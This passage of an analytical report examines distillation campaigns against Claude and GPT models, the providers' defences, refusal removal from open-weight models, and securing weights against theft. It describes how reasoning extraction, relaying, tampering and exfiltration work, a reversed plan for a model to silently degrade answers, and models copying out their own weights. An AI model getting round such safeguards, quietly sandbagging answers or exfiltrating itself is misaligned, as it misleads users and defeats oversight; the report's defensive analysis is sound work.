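| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | Not mentioned | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not mentioned | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not mentioned | No count |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who was copying fastest. DeepSeek's rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average. Some exchanges also did not become training material for a student model. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own models.

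Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. It covers StepFun and five companies from Anthropic's list. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. "Billions" is low compared with Anthropic's figures. If Alibaba's 151 million answers averaged only 500 tokens, that one campaign would have produced about 75 billion tokens in three months.

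OpenAI's accusation, on 30 September, was narrower. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July that fitted a pattern for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, it had found 15,000 suspicious users. It linked a core group of them to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". OpenAI published no success rate, so the 16,000 requests can't be added to or compared with Anthropic's totals.

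### Customers of Kimi who were talking to Claude

In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of selling Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to it through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of relaying requests.

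A relayed request still passes through the original runtime, so Anthropic could block it, log it or end the relaying by closing the accounts. It could also read what Moonshot's customers had asked. One customer thought the request was going to Kimi. Anthropic assesses that this customer probably belonged to the Chinese military and wanted help analysing footage of one person from a surveillance archive that held video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

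Once Moonshot has trained Kimi on the saved answers, a customer can send a similar request to Kimi instead. That request never reaches Anthropic, so its filters cannot act on it and its staff do not learn of it. A customer could use both the relay and the trained Kimi in the same week without noticing a difference, but the relay is unauthorised access to a hosted model, and the trained Kimi is a reproduced copy.

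Because the requests passed through the runtime, Anthropic had a chance to refuse them. But it detected the relay only after hundreds of thousands of requests had gone through on accounts that its sign-up checks had accepted.

Relaying also makes outside tests harder to interpret. If someone had compared Kimi's hosted service with Claude during those ten days and found that the two reasoned alike, Claude might have written some of the "Kimi" answers. A fair comparison would have to use a copy of Kimi that the tester had downloaded and run independently.

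### From traffic to a trained model

An accusation of copying involves four claims: that the requests arrived, that a particular company sent them, that it trained a particular model on the answers, and that the training made a real difference. A provider's records are good evidence for the first claim and can support the second, but the provider usually cannot see the training.

Anthropic attributed its February cases using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Request data in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to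 the new model within 24 hours. By contrast, Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and that the company declined to add any "for security reasons".

No outsider can check these attributions, because neither company has published its logs. Both have interests at stake. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on chips, and NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* notes that cheap rivals could undercut the company as it prepares to go public. The same article reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the relaying, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond. China's Commerce Ministry says that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) describes the American campaign against distillation as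 a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open-source models.

Even so, large-scale collection probably took place. Anthropic's account is specific enough to embarrass the company if it were wrong, and OpenAI, a direct competitor, independently describes similar behaviour by some of the same companies. The agencies' support is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they may have relied partly on the companies' own records.

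The evidence is weaker on which models were trained on the answers. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 is the public model that Anthropic built on Mythos, with stricter filters. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Anthropic's Opus models, and it does not describe a Moonshot campaign against Fable.

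The dates also limit what Fable could have contributed to K3, since Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, only five or six weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, when distilled text can improve a model quickly, but it must have done most of K3's training before Fable was available. The government's claim and a version of Moonshot's denial could therefore both be true if Moonshot used some of Fable's answers but does not regard K3 as a product of distillation.

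The joint advisory is careless about which model learned from which. It dates DeepSeek's R1 to early 2025 and lists the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and its sister model V3. Anthropic had not released any of the four Claude models on that list when R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models later that year, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions. But the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period from late 2024 to mid-2025 when the agencies say the distillation took place. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model whose outputs Moonshot could have trained on without a fraudulent account. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for such details, but they do not show that the campaigns were invented.

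### How much the copies gained

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic said in February that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but neither statement includes a measurement.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives a more cautious outside assessment, describing the benefits as "very jagged". A company that has no training process of its own for some skill can gain a lot by quickly collecting a better model's answers, but gain little elsewhere. Interconnects also considers most distillation fairly mundane, with developers using many tokens to have a model clean and refine their existing data. Several of the cases fit that description. Zhipu's use of Claude to tidy reasoning and Xiaomi's use of it to judge answers would have improved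 their training data without necessarily giving their models knowledge or skills unique to Claude.

Only the copier has the materials to properly measure how much the copied answers contributed, which requires training the same model with and without them. Comparing finished models is a poor substitute. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) points out that similar outputs do not establish that one company trained on another's outputs. Two models may resemble each other because both learned from the same websites, which now contain a lot of text written by older models.

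Anthropic has run its own distillation experiments. It reports that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can significantly improve a student model's programming, reasoning and tool use, and that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is the most direct support for premise 4 from a company whose models others have copied, but Anthropic gave no scores.

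Anthropic has also become more definite about refusals. In February it wrote that copies were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and in September it wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer". Neither statement came with a test of how the Qwen or Kimi models respond to harmful requests. The September wording is correct for filters and account limits, but laboratory results on trained refusals are mixed.

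### Checking accounts

Providers can try to keep copiers from getting an account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so copiers go through proxy services, known there as "transfer stations", which resell access to American models. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use keys stolen from real customers. According to Just Security, Anthropic found that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

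Anthropic has tightened its checks for the education, security research and startup programmes that fraudsters most often exploited. It can require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who do not. It now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts so it can act against them together. Even that may only slow a large company down. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

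The defences burden honest users, who have to hand over identity documents or may lose their access by mistake, and the students and small companies that the special programmes were meant to help. Identity checks also do little to stop someone with a genuine passport from reselling access. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, does not expect the United States to defeat this market.

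### Detecting copiers by their traffic

A provider can also look at how accounts behave, though a single account often reveals little. Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests came to about 56 per account over ten days, or fewer than six a day, which many office workers would exceed. OpenAI's 16,000 requests came to about four per user. Alibaba's campaign was much easier to notice at its peak, when it averaged roughly 850 exchanges per account per day.

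Detection therefore depends on comparing accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are very unlikely to come from ordinary customers. The advisory recommends watching for other signs, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. The agencies add that copiers spread their requests across cloud platforms and resellers so that no single company sees the whole pattern, and switch routes automatically when one is blocked.

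Anthropic also runs classifiers on individual requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company's claim that they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applies to single requests, 10 million legitimate requests could produce up to 10,000 false alarms. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that some honest customers will therefore pay for answers they never received.

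The classifiers also need data, so Anthropic stores Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft has restricted the model internally because of this retention, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic also loses revenue from the traffic it blocks. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable.

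Some of the behaviour these systems look for is also legitimate. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that OpenAI and others offer business customers tools for distillation. The provider then has to decide whether a customer is training a permitted model or a competing one, and may not be able to tell from the requests.

### Hiding the reasoning, and the reported results

Providers have put most effort into protecting their models' reasoning. Flaws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made hidden reasoning recoverable until the three companies fixed them in 2026.

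OpenAI tested its newer protections with automated attacks that adapt to the model's responses. According to OKDIARIO, it used six models as attackers. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

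At the old average, 16,000 attempts on earlier reasoning would have produced about 8,600 successes, and at the new one they would produce 32. But the average doesn't show how successes are spread across methods. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every method works once in 500 attempts, or that one method in 500 works every time, in which case a copier needs to find that method only once. Anthropic saw a company search in a similar way, running a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then building a larger campaign on the few that worked. OpenAI's adaptive attacks are also meant to search this way, which makes its figures more convincing than those from a fixed list of attacks, but the success rate of the best single method would be more informative than the average.

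Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence from actual use that the data harvested by distillers has fallen by "around 90 to 99%". The Straits Times quotes another version of the claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These appear to be the same result, since a tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is 99%. If so, the 90 to 99% figure covers only reasoning tokens, not everything a copier can collect.

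The figure also depends on what Anthropic can detect, because any campaign its systems missed after the change would be left out of the count and make the fall look larger. Clubic notes that the result is based on internal evaluations, and that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will work against new methods.

Even a large percentage cut may leave a copier with enough data to train on. If the new defences had cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 99%, about 1.5 million would have remained, nearly twice the number of examples on which DeepSeek trained its student models. A 90% cut would have left 15 million. The same percentage cut would hurt a smaller group, collecting fewer exchanges, much more.

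Keeping the reasoning secret also protects some skills better than others. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested several defences that change what a model's users can see. Only removing the reasoning badly hurt the student's mathematics, where it scored 31.4%, compared with 67.8% without the defence. Removing the reasoning had no effect on the student's coding. Programming was one of the main targets in Anthropic's cases, and MiniMax's campaign targeted only programming and tool use. In OpenAI's comparison of two students, exact reasoning also gave only a limited benefit.

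Honest users also see a summary instead of the steps that led to an answer, which makes the answer harder to check. Several developers had to rework their software to fit Anthropic's new restrictions on conversations and reasoning, according to Clubic.

### Altering answers for suspected copiers

A provider that suspects copying can answer the request with a less useful response instead of blocking it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected campaigns. Blocking alerts the copier, who can then try another account, whereas a worse answer might go into the training data unnoticed.

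When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the model's documentation included a plan to quietly reduce the quality of answers to prompts that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust any test of the model, because a poor answer might be deliberate. Anthropic reversed the plan the next day and told *Wired* that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice each time.

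Accounts disagree about what the silent measure covered. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* (2026) describes it as a measure against distillation. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the launch announcement, which listed distillation among the subjects that already led to a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The silent measure most likely applied to people asking for help with building advanced models, a group that overlaps with copiers. According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic made the measure silent because that was quicker to introduce and produced fewer false positives.

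Altered answers may not work well as a defence. The advisory says that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. In mathematics and programming, a program can check each answer, so the copier can discard the wrong ones and lose only the money spent on them. Subtle errors would be harder to detect in subjects such as medicine or law, but there they would also be more dangerous to a real customer whom the provider had mistaken for a copier. Altered answers could also harm innocent people when a copier relays them to its own customers. Altered replies to Moonshot's accounts, for example, would have gone to customers who thought they were using Kimi.

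### Refusals as a defence, and the move to weaker targets

Ordinary refusals can also keep useful answers out of a copier's training data. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to improve its GLM models' hacking skills by collecting Fable's solutions to security challenges, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled so much of the data.

Zhipu then turned to another American company's best model for the solutions, and to Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic writes that Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The campaign preceded the release of Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US centre for evaluating AI models rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that capability came from distillation, but anyone can now download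 the model and run it without Zhipu's filters or those of the companies whose models it copied.

Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in October. *The Information*, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their latest models after Anthropic's defences made Claude harder to copy. IBTimes UK, summarising the report, stresses that no public technical evidence confirms it. If the report is true, part of the fall Anthropic measured happened because copying moved to a competitor.

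Moves like these give providers a good reason to share what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI pass on technical indicators, such as the addresses and patterns that identify a network of accounts, to other developers and the authorities. OpenAI has also shared its findings through the Frontier Model Forum. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one company's discovery can expose several campaigns. But a customer whom one provider wrongly flags could lose access to several. Sharing also works only if the cloud companies and resellers that offer the same models take part. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI still had to make sure that versions of its models hosted by partners had the same protections as its own.

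### Answers that leave with ordinary customers

All these defences depend on the copier sending recognisable requests, but a copier can instead buy transcripts of other people's conversations with the model. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that sat between Claude and its users and logged what passed through. Those users were asking about their own work and had no intention of copying the model, so their requests had no repeated template, coordinated timing or intent to copy that a classifier could have found.

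Such transcripts may also make better training material than a copier's own prompts. They cover what people actually want from a model, including follow-up questions and corrections, and they have already passed every check in the original runtime. Anthropic reports that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges for training.

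A provider can forbid resellers to keep logs and cut off those it catches, but it cannot stop customers from saving the code or reports they paid for. Defences can reduce the number of answers that reach copiers, but the provider could reduce it to zero only by having no customers.

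## What a leaked copy of the weights keeps and loses

A leaked copy has every ability that training put into the original, because the weights are the same. Premise 4 is therefore much easier to establish for a leaked copy than for a copy trained on the original's answers.

According to RAND (2024), an American research institute, a thief would still need the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights file, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, which would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output at half a cent per thousand.

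A leaked copy stays as capable as it was when it leaked unless its new owner trains it further. Meanwhile, the original developer keeps training better models.

A leaked copy also keeps the model's trained tendency to refuse. Given the same text, it declines requests about as often as the original did, until somebody changes the weights.

### The controls that stay behind

A thief with only the weights of Claude Fable 5 would run it without its strict filters. Stealing the filters as well would make little difference. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off.

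Tool permissions, such as the rule that blocked the weather request about Tokyo, stay on the operator's machines. A new owner writes new ones and can let the copy run any command on any computer they control. But the copy also loses the tools the developer had connected, such as a search service, so the new owner may have to replace those before the loss of the old permissions matters.

Logs are most useful when someone misuses a model in a way that the filters miss. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. If those people had run a leaked copy on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no record of what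 they asked.

In the same case, Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. But someone using a leaked copy has no account for the developer to ban.

Later fixes do not reach the copy either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. If somebody had copied the faulty weights while they were in use, that copy would still have the same fault today, because replacing a model on OpenAI's servers does not change copies stored elsewhere.

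Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not recall those copies, and anyone who finds a flaw in the old version useful will keep it. The security company Mindgard told CBS News that it had bypassed the restrictions on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and got it to produce instructions for weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot, but even if Moonshot trains a more resistant version, people can keep using the weaker one.

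The developer also loses the power to retire the model, a power OpenAI used after the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. Even recovering the thief's own file would then achieve little, because other copies would remain.

### Leaks up to December 2026

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, appeared online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model circulating under the name Miqu had been leaked. A press report at the time put its performance close to GPT-4's.

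These cases show that a developer cannot recall a leaked model. They are a poor guide to how well a company that keeps its best models closed would guard them, because both companies also publish weights deliberately and many outsiders already had LLaMA when it leaked.

No theft of a leading developer's frontier weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. The escapes that the Center for AI Safety reported in the summer of 2026 involved the models' actions. The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a company may not notice that someone has copied a file, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

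### How long trained refusals last

Outsiders cannot test whether a thief could remove a closed model's refusals, but they can test this on open-weight models, most of which come with trained refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can remove most of these refusals quickly and cheaply.

Many people have done so and shared the results. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered in one common way to remove their refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in November that more than 6,500 models on the site had tags for this kind of alteration in July. A search cited by CBS News found over 8,000.

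These figures probably overstate the number of distinct models, since people can post the same altered model in several sizes and formats. They also don't measure how many people use the models, or for what. Some users may be tired of models that refuse harmless questions. But the figures show that removing refusals has become common, so a thief would not need to invent a way to do it.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) measured how far tampering can remove a model's refusals. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, usually trying 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. A grader then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the model complied with a specific and convincing answer. After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Those with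 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without this condition, they would have counted more attacks, including some that left the model much less useful. One Qwen model, for example, became highly compliant, but its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would be of little help to a criminal. Worryingly, attackers could make models comply without such a loss.

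Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.88. The grader judged only whether the answers were specific and convincing, so a high score does not mean that the instructions would work.

Harmless training also weakened refusals, as it did in the distillation experiments. After Hossain and colleagues retrained an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters on harmless material, it scored 0.35 on average, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. A new owner who wants to keep the refusals may therefore lose some just by adapting the copy to a new job.

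There is some evidence that retraining can undo safeguards in closed models too, although OpenAI and Anthropic may train refusals more thoroughly than the developers of open-weight models do. Some companies let customers retrain hosted models through a controlled service, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that undid safeguards used such services. A thief would have fewer restrictions than those customers. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make this onerous.

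### Training against tampering

Some researchers have tried to make it harder to remove a model's refusals through retraining. In a method called TAR, the developer simulates such an attack during the model's own training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. The aim is for the model to keep refusing after a real attacker retrains it.

Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama that TAR's developers had published. Its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on knowledge, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few companies would sell a model that had lost so much, even if its refusals were somewhat harder to remove.

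Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Two of the defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which was limited to 64 training steps and used data of which only 2% was harmful. With carefully chosen settings, one of them, Booster, reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the stronger form of the same attack, every version of both defences left the score at 0.82 or higher.

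The weak attack resembles what a customer might get past a company that controls the retraining and checks the data, so these defences could be worth having on a hosted service. But a thief with the weights can retrain the model for any number of steps and use entirely harmful data.

Claims of much greater resistance call for some caution. Papers on tamper resistance often report that a defence held for thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier review by Casper and colleagues, write that the best defences have held for only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

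### Leaving the knowledge out

Tampering with refusals is worthwhile because the knowledge behind them is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the training data to keep such knowledge out. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack biological knowledge that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

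The stricter filter used by O'Brien and colleagues dropped any document containing at least two terms from a long list, which removed about 8% of the documents. A gentler version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and could keep them based on the result. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on tests of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

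The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Retraining on text unrelated to biology also failed to restore the knowledge in the filtered models, though it quickly undid the suppression in the others.

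O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this gives limited protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and someone who can run 100 steps of retraining can usually run several thousand more. The team thinks good training text would be harder to get than computing power. Making the stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and producing material on real weapons would presumably take rarer expertise.

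A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given a scientific passage containing the answer. Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this. But none of their models, including those with both defences, resisted retraining combined with supplied passages. A leaked copy with a search tool may therefore recover some of what the filter removed, although its user could also search without the model.

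Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It has worked for precise scientific knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they leave open whether it can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computers. This gap is serious because Anthropic restricted Mythos over its hacking skill.

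In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a finer filter. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they trained models to ignore only medical words and phrases, because removing a whole document for a few sentences of medicine wastes the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The finely filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

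The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for applying it to much larger models. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it does not understand. Their filtered models learned such refusals better than an unfiltered model did.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They also chose medicine as the topic to remove, and filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. At every fiftieth training step, they made the model slightly worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To measure the result, they retrained each finished model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

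For a model with about a billion parameters, it took 0.10 million tokens of retraining to undo filtering alone. Suppression raised this to 2.09 million, a factor of about 20, with little damage to general abilities. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model and grew with each larger one. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion used in the billion-parameter model's original training.

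Filtering lasted for 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study and 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, which may be because the studies used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions about a narrow field. Glarou and Jaggi mainly measured how well a much smaller model predicted the words of medical articles, and a model might get better at that by learning how such articles sound before it learns much medicine. This explanation is a guess, but it fits their finding that the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the merely filtered one at the end of a longer attack.

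All of these models are much smaller than frontier models. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could be enough to teach them the subject. A developer also has to decide on filtering before training begins, and cannot add this protection to a copy that has already leaked.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could filter sensitive knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate database, and connect the database only for customers it trusts. This would move an ability out of the weights and into the runtime, so a thief who took only the weights would not get it. The thief could give the model other documents, but would have to find them first.

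### Keeping the file from leaving

Because safeguards inside the weights offer only limited protection, a developer also has to prevent the weights from being stolen or leaked. RAND (2024) identified 38 ways an attacker might access a model's weights, in nine categories that range from tricking an employee to a military takeover. RAND estimated that an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance.

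RAND proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last, starting with amateurs. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of an industry task force, describes the third level as protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth as protection against a state that has made the company a priority target. RAND's early recommendations included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people reach them. In 2024 companies had not widely adopted these measures, although RAND considered all of them feasible within a year.

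RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns the third level into a detailed framework of 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND estimates that a company could put the controls in place in six to 12 months.

The leading AI companies do not yet seem to have the security they need. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their practices, said that neither had fully reached Level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had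 reached the required level.

In May 2025 Thiergart had informally guessed that most leading labs were between the second and third levels. A guess and an assessment reported second-hand are a poor basis for measuring progress, but they show no sign of a large improvement in the 18 months between them.

### An enclave for the weights

The most demanding proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the task force that Thiergart helps to lead. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because the task force wants companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

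The proposed network has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in more isolated areas of it called weight enclaves, each in a single building, where only approved and signed software can run. Researchers and AI agents do most of their work outside the enclaves and send requests in. Physical security matters as much as network security, since a terabyte of data fits on a portable drive. The draft requires special clearance and at least two people together for unescorted access to the most sensitive zones.

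Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to hold even if an attacker defeats the other defences undetected. A software limit could not offer the same assurance, because an attacker who controlled the software could change it.

The draft also counts AI models among the possible thieves. The same cap would apply to a model that tried to copy out its own weights as to a human intruder, but this first version has no measures designed specifically for that case.

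These precautions would slow daily work. Training one model across several sites may become infeasible if large amounts of data have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives. The secure data centres that RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes for running finished models have similar drawbacks, because their connections are limited and their software is fixed. Their links physically carry data in only one direction. RAND says companies could build these centres with proven technology, but because of their limits it recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

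### How long a theft would take

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second, and 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at one megabit, or a million bits, per second.

The extra time gives the defenders more chances to notice. Suppose they have a 5% chance of detecting the transfer on any given day. They would then have about a 99% chance of detecting it at least once over 93 days, compared with about half a percent over 2.2 hours. The real chance would depend on how well the thief hid the traffic. A thief who accepted a less precise copy could store each weight in half a byte instead of one, which would cut the 93 days to about 46.

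Answers take up much less storage than weights. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples had 4,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, the full set would take up 12.8 gigabytes.

| Outbound limit | One terabyte of weights | 800,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.8 hours |
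| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 28 hours |

A limit on output volume that delays copying of the weights for three months would let through, in little more than a day, enough material to train a capable student model. The limit measures only volume, so it applies equally to a copier's answers and anyone else's.

A busy commercial service could not use such a low limit. Sending customers 100 billion tokens a day, at four bytes each, would take an average of about 37 megabits per second for the answers alone. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have a terabyte of weights in two and a half days. The cap works best when the weights are far larger than all the other data that has to leave, which Thiergart and colleagues state as an assumption. They say a company needs other controls where that assumption fails.

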